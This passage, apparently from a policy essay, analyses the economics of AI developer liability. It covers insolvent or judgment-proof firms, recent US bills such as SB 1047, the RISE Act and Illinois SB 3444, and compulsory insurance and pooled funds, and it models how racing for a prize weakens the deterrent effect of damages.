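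Shavell had assumed, for simplicity, that spending on care doesn't reduce what the company has left to pay its victims. In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) has the company pay for both out of the same money. This makes care slightly cheaper for the owners, because if an accident bankrupts the company, they would have lost the money anyway. In the example, a firm that buys the program still has a 1% chance of losing everything, so the $1 billion program costs its owners $990 million on average, and care starts to pay once the firm has $49.5 billion in assets instead of $50 billion.

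That change is tiny, but it grows with the chance of an accident. Beard showed that a company at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care or too little, and that a richer company does not always take more. This is a reason not to assume that every poor developer is careless, but it does little to support strict liability where accidents are rare and very large.

### Insolvency as a business strategy

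Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) argue in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that Beard's result relies on owners leaving spare cash in the company, where victims can take it. Sensible owners would pay the cash to themselves as dividends. Each dollar spent on care would then cost them a full dollar, and Shavell's conclusion that they take too little care would hold again.

Their larger point is that a company can deliberately make itself unable to pay damages. The careful firm in the example could move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with $20 billion in assets and cancel the safety program. If courts respected the separation, the firm's expected cost would fall from $2 billion to $600 million. Some oil shippers prepared to split their fleets into single-ship companies when Congress toughened liability for spills in 1990.

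Van 't Veld and colleagues then model price competition between rich and poor companies. Suppose, leaving aside spending on safety, that investors expect to earn $100,000 a year on every $1 million of capital, and that each $1 million brings a 1% annual chance of a $50 million accident. A company rich enough to pay for accidents has to earn $600,000 a year per $1 million, to cover the investors' return and $500,000 of expected damages. A company with only $1 million can lose no more than that, so its expected damages are $10,000 and it has to earn only $110,000. It can charge less than a fifth of the rich company's price, and in the model only the smallest companies survive.

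That result requires large companies to have no cost advantage in production or in preventing accidents. Advanced AI doesn't meet this requirement, because a company with $1 million cannot train a leading model. Preventing accidents may also be cheaper at scale, since a safeguard developed once can protect every user of a model. When Van ’t Veld and colleagues allow for such advantages, they find that liability is certain to benefit society if the economies of scale in preventing accidents meet one condition, but warn that it may otherwise be a gamble.

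However, a large AI developer can have few assets. If it rents its computing power and spends investors' money as fast as it arrives, it could train an expensive model and still have very little left to compensate its victims.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki predicted in "The Death of Liability" (*Yale Law Journal*, 1996) that many companies would arrange their affairs this way, and described several methods. A company can borrow against everything it owns, so that its lenders collect before its victims do. It can keep its valuable property in one legal entity and do its dangerous work in another, or move its assets to a foreign haven. LoPucki expected computers to make these methods cheaper, until the threat of damages deterred hardly anyone.

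James J. White replied to LoPucki that he had looked for this trend in the finances of public companies and found little sign of it. Steven Schwarcz argued that for most companies, making themselves judgment-proof would be irrational, partly because the people they do business with would charge more for the added risk. Thirty years later, large American companies still pay large judgments, so LoPucki's general prediction looks wrong. The prediction is more plausible for a developer whose possible damages are many times its assets, because it has more to gain from keeping those assets out of victims' reach.

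### The campaign against SB 1047

If heavy liability helps careless and foreign developers, one response is to limit it, which the policy writer Dean Ball advocates in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Ball notes that new technologies have often flourished where the law limited lawsuits, as it did for COVID vaccines and rocket launches. He also worries that judges could impose strict liability on AI without any legislature voting for it.

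Ball suggests several compromises. Developers could accept a regulator's rules in exchange for protection from lawsuits, or earn that protection by following industry best practice. More ambitiously, AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers, and developers that took part would be protected from tort claims. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, though bystanders would have no say in the terms. Ball does not think contracts would be enough for catastrophes. He doesn't expect lawsuits to help much with catastrophes either, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme risks.

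The best-known fight over AI liability concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a very large model to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

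OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, because they cannot control how others use them. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it in the name of open innovation.

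Other developers took a different view. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it applied to models based on their size and cost, and he thought smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

Some of these objections fit the five channels, particularly the fear that talent and business would go elsewhere. But SB 1047 required reasonable care rather than imposing strict liability, so it belongs in the negligence row of the table. In that row, the careful firm is better off than with no liability if the law also covers its rival, and no worse off if it doesn't. Opponents would have to show that courts would often mistake careful developers for careless ones, or that complying would cost more than the protection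 was worth.

### Two bills to limit liability

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It would make an AI developer immune from lawsuits over errors its product made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish how it tested the product and what instructions govern the product's behavior, and warn professionals about known failures. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety. If it failed to update the documents within 30 days of finding a serious new fault, it would lose its immunity for harm that resulted.

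The bill excludes recklessness, willful misconduct and fraud, and it would not protect a developer whose agent broke into a stranger's bank account. According to PYMNTS, Lummis said that it "doesn’t create blanket immunity for AI". The bill would also weaken the third channel, because a developer would gain protection by publishing what it knows.

PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed the bill as still before the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

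The Illinois General Assembly considered a much broader shield in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Developers would not be liable for certain catastrophes unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. The shield would cover only catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The catastrophe would also have to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that, without meaningful human involvement, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

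To qualify, a developer would publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. It could also qualify by agreeing to certain European Union safety requirements, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, if it had already written a comparable protocol. The shield covered only models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train or used more than $100 million of computing.

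OpenAI testified for the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a rival bill on safety plans and incident reports. Neither position proves much about how carefully either company builds its models, since a company can gain customers or political goodwill from the side it takes.

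OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield, according to a report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill to bring state and national safety rules closer together, and that people had mistaken its silence on the shield for approval. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a later version of the rival bill, SB 315.

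The shield bill stalled when the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, which requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that the attorney general will enforce the law and that private citizens can sue over violations only under its whistleblower protections.

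### Whom a shield protects

SB 3444's liability protection excluded recklessness only in the narrow legal sense, so a developer that skipped important tests because it never thought about the danger might still have qualified. The bill required developers to describe their testing and follow the description, but set no minimum standard for the tests. A careless developer could have published a short list of easy tests, run them all, and been safe from lawsuits.

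If SB 3444 would have covered the $100 billion accident in the example and both firms met its conditions, the careless firm would lead by $1 billion, as it does with no liability, because the careful firm would still pay for its program and the careless firm would pay nothing. Against a poor rival, the careful firm would prefer this to strict liability, under which it trails by $1.4 billion, but it would do better still under negligence, where it trails by $400 million. Against a rich rival, the bill's shield would leave the careful firm worse off than either rule, since it leads by $1 billion under strict liability and $2 billion under negligence.

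Gabriel Weil told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in return for "a very weak requirement". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. The public may agree with them. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) reports that Wisor, an advocate from the Secure AI Project, said 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But this is an advocacy group's poll, and people are probably inclined to say no when asked about exempting companies.

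A shield could instead protect only developers that had taken reasonable care, leaving careless ones liable. Ball's proposal to protect companies that follow best practice comes close to this, provided the practices are good. Negligence law already holds only careless developers liable when courts apply it well, but a statute could still help by specifying in advance which precautions count, so that a careful developer's survival would not depend on a jury's judgment.

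To deal with companies that cannot pay damages, Shavell considers making them buy insurance, requiring them to hold minimum assets, and extending liability to parent companies or others who can control them. He also discusses direct safety regulation, and prison for people who would risk a company's money but not their own freedom. He does not propose a cap on damages as a remedy.

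## The case for making every developer able to pay

In the two-firm example, strict liability puts the careful firm ahead of a careless rival that can pay for the accident, but further behind one that can't. Supporters of a third position would fix this by making sure every developer can pay, whether by requiring insurance, setting up a government fund, or making developers cover one another's unpaid damages. The effect of these rules would depend on how many developers can't pay now.

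### Who could survive a $20 billion award

Trout tested this in 2025 by asking which developers a $20 billion award would bankrupt. That is about the most any one company can insure, since the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are for a few billion dollars. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain from a legal requirement to buy it, though he says the company did not pay for the research.

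He expected Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet to survive easily, because each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral, worth about $6 billion, would probably have failed. Most of what they own is software and know-how, which is hard to sell in bankruptcy, and their staff could leave for rivals.

Trout was less sure that Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, or OpenAI, worth $300 billion but losing some $5 billion a year, could pay. Both would probably have needed new money from investors, who might have pulled out instead. Elon Musk's xAI looked safer because Musk could support it himself.

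The leading start-ups are much richer now. OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations (Schneier and Sanders, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). Anthropic listed in November with an offering of about $81 billion, and the Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). If most of the $81 billion went to the company rather than to existing shareholders, Anthropic could pay a $20 billion award in cash.

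xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion. Alphabet and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when Trout ran his test, and only a collapse would put $20 billion beyond them. OpenAI is the least certain of the leaders, since its own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion for 2026, but a company that investors value at anything near $1 trillion can usually raise $20 billion.

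Many smaller developers would still fail. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raised roughly $600 million each. (Alibaba, which also builds leading models, could pay $20 billion if a court could make it.)

In the example, the safety program is worth buying under strict liability once a firm has $50 billion to lose. Anthropic probably had less than that in 2025 and almost certainly has more now. The rival with $20 billion therefore resembles a second-tier start-up or a smaller Chinese lab more than any of the leading American developers. For a $100 billion accident, inability to pay has become a problem mainly among smaller developers.

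### Disasters that no developer could pay for

Larger disasters would still bankrupt any developer. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an illustration by Dean Ball, the policy writer who favors limits on liability. In it, a criminal uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that a company has little incentive to prevent such a harm if doing so is costly today. Ball has a personal interest in the question, because he has announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Even if its shares had kept their November value, Anthropic could have paid only about a third of the $5 trillion.

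Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague and calculates how much incentive is missing. Much of a company's value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, so Baker assumes the company is bankrupt once it owes $400 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the public's expected loss is $500 million and the company's is $40 million.

The company would still spend something on prevention, and the first dollars usually do the most good. In Baker's model of diminishing returns, the company spends $13.3 million, while the best amount for society is $35.2 million. Spending the other $22 million would cut the public's expected loss in the model from about $109 million to under $9 million.

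Insurance can't close a gap that wide. In the interview with Filan, Weil gave the example of an accident that kills a million people, which no plausible policy would cover. At $10 million per life, the damages would be $10 trillion. By Trout's figures, all American property and liability insurers together have a financial cushion of about $1.1 trillion, which must also cover hurricanes and car crashes.

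### What insurers offer now

Developers can currently buy very little insurance. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed the market in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025. Specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and the upper figure comes from Trout's employer.

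Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover.

More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from standard business policies, CSIS reports, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. W. R. Berkley's wording would exclude any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI. Other insurers want the option of excluding AI later. AIG, for example, obtained permission for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that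 by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most business customers had not checked theirs.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives two reasons for the lack of insurance against AI catastrophes. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, which hardly exist for AI, and the losses from a single disaster could exceed any one insurer's capital. Ordinary insurance also relies on customers rarely having losses at the same time, but a fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of businesses on the same day.

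The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market for AI insurance to grow as the one for cyberattacks did. They may well be right about routine claims. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and the coverage available for AI is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. If the poorer firm in the example bought as much coverage as OpenAI reportedly has, the safety program would save it $406 million instead of $400 million.

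### Minimum assets

Supporters of the third position have proposed several ways to make developers pay for more of the harm they risk. The table applies them to the firm with $20 billion in assets deciding whether to buy the $1 billion safety program. It assumes that the firm is strictly liable for the $100 billion accident and that insurers and the government can judge each firm's risk correctly.

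| Rule | What the program saves the firm | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $0.4 billion | No |
| Hold at least $50 billion in assets | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| Buy $20 billion of insurance | $0.8 billion | No |
| Share a capped pool with its rival, as nuclear operators do | $0.21 billion | No |
| Buy government cover for the other $80 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
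| Rival pays what the firm cannot | $0.4 billion | Only if the rival contributes $0.6 billion |

The simplest rule would let a developer release a dangerous model only if it held enough assets to pay for the harm the model might cause. A regulator would have to make sure those assets remained available to compensate victims. A $50 billion minimum would also exclude a start-up with $20 billion, whether it was careful or careless, and leave the market to the largest companies.

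Trout doubts that a smaller minimum would achieve much. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash. His earlier work treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. He was surprised to conclude that it isn't, and he now puts more weight on competition between developers and on overconfidence. He still wants compulsory insurance, mainly because an insurer with its own money at stake would check the developer's work.

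### Compulsory insurance

Suppose the law made the poorer firm buy $20 billion of insurance on top of its $20 billion in assets. A fair premium would be $600 million without the safety program and $200 million with it. Counting the premium, the expected loss of its own assets and the price of the program, the firm's total cost would be $1.2 billion without the program and $1.4 billion with it. The firm would still save money by skipping the program, because it has $40 billion at stake and the program pays for itself only above $50 billion.

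Even so, the requirement would help the careful firm by cutting its rival's lead from $1.4 billion to $800 million, which is less than the $1 billion lead the rival has when nobody is liable. Under a negligence rule, where care becomes worth its cost at about $33 billion, the same insurance would be enough to make the rival buy the program if courts and insurers could recognize care.

Insurers might charge much more than a fair premium. They told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost around 6% to 10% of the amount insured. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost between $1.2 billion and $2 billion. If insurers couldn't tell a careful start-up from a careless one, they would charge both the same. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that even if strict liability prevents some accidents, it can leave the people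 it protects worse off if it raises their own cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

Trout would require insurance only from the few most advanced developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has no reason to challenge its owner. Trout argues against a broader requirement that would cover many companies and many small harms, with limits of about $100 million, and let insurers exclude catastrophes. He thinks insurers would certainly exclude them and would put little effort into judging the remaining risks.

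Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of cover. Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly. Either way, a single insurer would probably serve the whole industry, which Trout considers an advantage. His model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

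In the example, Trout's $2 billion of cover would raise the poorer firm's savings from the program to only $440 million. The premium alone would not lead the firm to buy proper safeguards, so his plan depends on the insurer refusing to cover a firm that lacks them.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and gave little attention to their customers' security. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have financed further attacks.

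Trout concedes that insurers would struggle to price one developer's risk against another's, but argues that they could still require specific precautions, as cyber insurers did with two-factor authentication. He adds that even crude premiums, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage developers from releasing too much too fast.

The first reply is stronger. With crude pricing, both firms in the example would pay the same, so the price wouldn't reward the safety program. An insurer could force a firm to buy the program by refusing to cover it otherwise. But a competing insurer could win the customer by dropping that condition. This is much of what went wrong with cyber insurance, and it is a good reason to want a single insurer. Someone would also have to check that the developer kept its promises. CSIS recommends that governments license independent bodies to do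 this, though Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

Unlike damages, liability insurance can be required before anyone is hurt. Texas imposed a similar requirement on oil and gas producers, and some of those with poor environmental records left the business. A country can also require insurance of foreign companies. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers that lack liability insurance, and in 2012 the United States and Europe blocked much of Iran's oil trade by cutting off that insurance. Similarly, a foreign AI developer might have to show proof of insurance to sell to American businesses, even if no American court could seize its assets. This would not work for a model that anyone can download for free.

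### The nuclear model

The best-known law of this kind is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power. Each American plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a second fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether the public will pay the rest. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) observes that the limit is based on the insurance available to the industry and does not limit the harm an accident could do.

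An industry report from July 2026, which CSIS summarizes, sketches a way to divide the losses from AI. Developers would bear about $500 million privately, and an industry pool in the low tens of billions would cover losses above that. CSIS would use federal money for losses that exceed the pool. The report's 37 authors include staff of AIUC, other insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of whom could gain if the public took on the largest losses.

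Suppose the two firms in the example shared a $20 billion pool equally, and liability ended there. A firm that caused the accident would lose $500 million plus its $10 billion share of the pool, so the safety program would save it only $210 million. The rich firm would also save only that much, compared with $2 billion under ordinary strict liability. Neither firm would buy the program. Victims of the rich firm would collect $20.5 billion instead of $100 billion, unless the government made up the difference.

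This gives some force to Weil's objection that a cap suits nuclear power better than AI. A nuclear operator has to satisfy safety inspectors regardless of how much it would owe after an accident. Trout replies that a high enough cap does little harm, because beyond some amount, more liability would not make developers or insurers more careful. In the example that amount is $50 billion, and the firm at fault would have to bear it without help from a pool.

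An AI disaster would also be harder to define than a nuclear one. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. CSIS warns that vague wording could delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether the attack, which cost Merck $1.4 billion, counted as an act of war. They did not settle until January 2024.

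### The state as insurer of last resort

A government could instead cover the losses that private insurers won't, and charge developers for it. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments already carry much of this risk, because they can't credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster. Developers currently get that protection free.

Under his plan, a developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size. To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers, on how likely various disasters were. Developers would want to give low answers, so the government would ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. It would also use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict the others' answers, and experts would earn the most for answers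 that turned out to be more common than predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same. The government would spend some of the fees on safety research.

In the two-firm example, government cover for the $80 billion that the poorer firm can't pay would cost the firm $2.4 billion without the safety program and $800 million with it. The firm would buy the program, and victims would collect the full $100 billion. This is the only rule in the table that gives the firm a clear reason of its own to take care.

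The program works only if the fee reflects each developer's own precautions. Trout criticizes the fee that nuclear operators used to pay for government cover, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so rewarded only building a smaller plant. But he also recommends tying the AI fee to the computing power used in training. If the survey did not separate careful developers from careless ones of the same size, both firms would pay the same fee and the poorer one would again skip the program.

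Trout thinks developers would respond more reliably to a known fee than to Weil's punitive damages, which depend on a jury. He accepts that neither the government nor a company could pay the victims of a disaster that threatened human survival. In that case, the fee would simply be a tax on risk.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on the state funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

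In the example, the poorer firm leaves $80 billion unpaid if it causes the accident. The chance of that is 3%, so the careful firm should expect to pay $2.4 billion for its rival, which would raise its total cost from $2 billion to $4.4 billion. If the rival bought the safety program, that expected bill would fall to $800 million. The careful firm would therefore gain $1.6 billion by making its rival careful, which gives it good reason to inspect the rival, share safety tools with it, or help pay for the program.

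The rival saves only $400 million from a $1 billion program, so the careful firm would have to contribute at least $600 million. The contribution would still be worthwhile, but it would subsidize the rival and leave the careful firm $2.8 billion behind, twice as far as under ordinary strict liability. Friedman's formula is meant to charge safer developers a smaller share, but the inputs he suggests mostly measure size, so a large, careful developer might pay more than a small, careless one.

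With more developers, each has less reason to police the others. If ten companies split the unpaid damages equally, persuading the careless firm to take care would save each of them $160 million. None would spend $600 million to do that alone, so they would have to organize a joint effort.

Friedman expects the objection that developers will take more risks if rivals pay for their mistakes. His simplest answer is that rivals would pay nothing until the developer at fault had run out of money, so that developer would have as much to lose as before. He also argues that victims already bear the losses from a bankrupt developer's recklessness, and that rivals are better placed to prevent it. A law could reduce the subsidy from rivals by requiring developers to insure themselves first. If the poorer firm had $20 billion of cover, the careful firm's expected bill would fall from $2.4 billion to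 $1.8 billion.

Antitrust law could make it harder for developers to police one another. They would need to see rivals' test results and perhaps their release plans, and an agreement to delay a risky model would also reduce competition. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements, because they weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he would write an exemption into the law to be sure. A broad exemption could let the largest developers agree on safety requirements that start-ups could not afford. Developers could avoid some of these problems by insuring one another through a mutual insurer, whose own inspectors would see the test results and release plans. Many of the largest American law firms, which compete fiercely for clients, already insure one another against malpractice claims in this way.

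## The case that racing outweighs the threat of damages

Compulsory insurance and shared funds are meant to make developers pay for the harm they risk. A fourth position holds that many developers would rush even if they paid the full cost, because coming first is worth far more than they could lose in damages.

Suppose the two firms in the example are level in a race for a prize worth $1 trillion, such as a lasting lead in advanced AI. The safety program still costs $1 billion, but it also takes time. If only one firm runs it, that firm's chance of winning falls from 50% to 45%, a loss worth $50 billion. The program therefore costs the firm $51 billion in total. It reduces the firm's risk of causing an accident from 3% to 1%, which saves only $2 billion in expected damages under strict liability if the accident costs $100 billion. The program would pay for itself only if the firm stood to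 lose at least $2.55 trillion in an accident, which is more than Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

| Chance of winning lost to the program | Total cost of care | Loss at stake that justifies it under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts judge care correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $50 billion | $33 billion |
| 0.1 points | $2 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion |
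| 0.5 points | $6 billion | $300 billion | $200 billion |
| 5 points | $51 billion | $2.55 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

The result depends a lot on how much the program slows the firm down. For a $100 billion accident, strict liability is enough to induce care as long as the program sets the firm back by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Liability could still persuade a developer to monitor a released model for misuse, which takes little time away from building the next one, but probably not to delay a release by six months.

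Most of the $51 billion is not a cost to society, because the rival gains the 5 points that the careful firm loses. If both firms ran the program, neither would fall behind, and each would expect to pay $2 billion (the program plus damages) instead of $3 billion. But each firm gains $49 billion by skipping the program, whatever its rival does.

A rule that bound both firms would solve this, which is the main argument for relying on regulation. A regulator can also stop a firm from releasing its model, which would deny it the prize. A firm that secretly skipped the program would have a 55% chance of winning $1 trillion. A 10% chance of being caught and barred from the market would reduce its expected winnings by $55 billion, which is more than it gained by cheating. However, the rule would have to cover every serious competitor, because both firms might lose ground to a foreign developer that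 could ignore it.

### Tort law as a supplement

Van der Merwe and colleagues want both tort law and regulation, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They worry that one company's carelessness can spread by giving its rivals less reason to be careful. Lawsuits can take years or even decades, and judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider full liability unfair. Some harms, such as election interference, rarely give anyone a claim for injury or property damage.

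They also describe a kind of winner's curse, in which the developers most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger. A regulator can require precautions regardless of what a developer believes about the danger.

Until Congress passes such rules, tort law can fill part of the gap. It would still be useful afterwards, because courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. Complying with the rule does not usually protect a company from liability, so developers would also have a reason to take precautions that the regulator had not thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

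Even Weil accepts that liability can't make a developer pay for speeding up its rivals, for example by publishing research that helps slower labs catch up. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil also points out that damages have little influence on governments, which can often claim immunity and whose officials care more about politics than money. If governments took over the leading labs, liability would have much less effect.

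Weil says only that winner-take-all races "may" cause problems that liability doesn't fully address. He has not accepted that the race is the main problem.

Kapelko proposes charging developers for speeding up the race in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). A broker would match labs that wanted to share data or computing power, and charge them for the extra risk. If a deal raised the chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 percentage point by bringing a release forward, the fee would be $1 billion. The broker would spend the fees on safety research. Labs would join voluntarily because the broker made deals easier to arrange. But a lab that sped up on its own would pay nothing, and Kapelko finds that the scheme can backfire if the research it funds also makes AI more capable.

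### How much of the race comes from the prize

The standard model of an AI race comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In it, each team gives up some speed for safety, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose two equally capable teams each plan for a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and care only about winning. Each then has a 45% chance of winning safely. If one team cuts its safety to 89%, it is certain to win, so its chance of winning safely rises to 89%. The other team then has the same reason to cut to 88%, and so on.

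In the model, teams take less risk if they care less about losing to each other. But as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so the team that causes it loses no more than the others.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each cause of racing contributes. The model follows three labs as they progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

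Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they acted together. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality, where each lab takes account of only a third of the danger its speed adds for the industry. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each force, starting from a 75% or a 25% chance of catastrophe. Some of the figures are calculated from Gan's formulas and percentages.

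| Forces at work | Time taken (75% case) | Chance of catastrophe (75% case) | Chance of catastrophe (25% case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| Contest only | 37 months | 33% | 8% |
| Hazard externality only | 55 months | 12% | 10% |
| Neither (one rule for all labs) | 69 months | 6% | 4% |

In the 75% case, removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would bring. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%, and they differ because each force makes the other worse. In the 25% case, the shares are 69% and 20%, and their average is 44%, so the contest is the larger cause on average only when catastrophe is very likely.

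These numbers describe a scenario and do not measure how real labs behave. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result.

Gan's model doesn't include damages, but the "contest only" row is close to what ideal liability would do. Each lab takes full account of the danger its own research creates for the industry. This cuts the risk by more than half in the first case and by about two-thirds in the second, even though the labs still compete for the prize. The risk might fall further if labs also had to count the harm to the public, which Gan leaves out.

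The threat of an ordinary court award couldn't deter a lab any further, because the lab would already have lost everything it had in the catastrophe. The lab would have to pay in advance, for instance through the fee that Trout proposes for government insurance.

Liability that slowed only one lab would reduce the risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to the level the common rule sets, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

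Regulation would also have to limit speed to have its full effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. With a common limit on research as well, the risk falls to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

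One of Gan's results goes against Weil's worry about publishing research. If every lab published all its findings at once, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Both could be right, because in Weil's example one developer publishes while the leaders keep their work secret. Gan also notes that foreign rivals would see the findings.

In Gan's model, the risk is 75% with three labs and 53% with two, which suggests that bankrupting a lab could even make the race safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But the labs in Gan's model are all equally careful, so it can't show what happens if the most careful one goes bankrupt, which is what the critics worry about.

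### Whether rivals would slow down together

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A company can say this without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence of what either would do.

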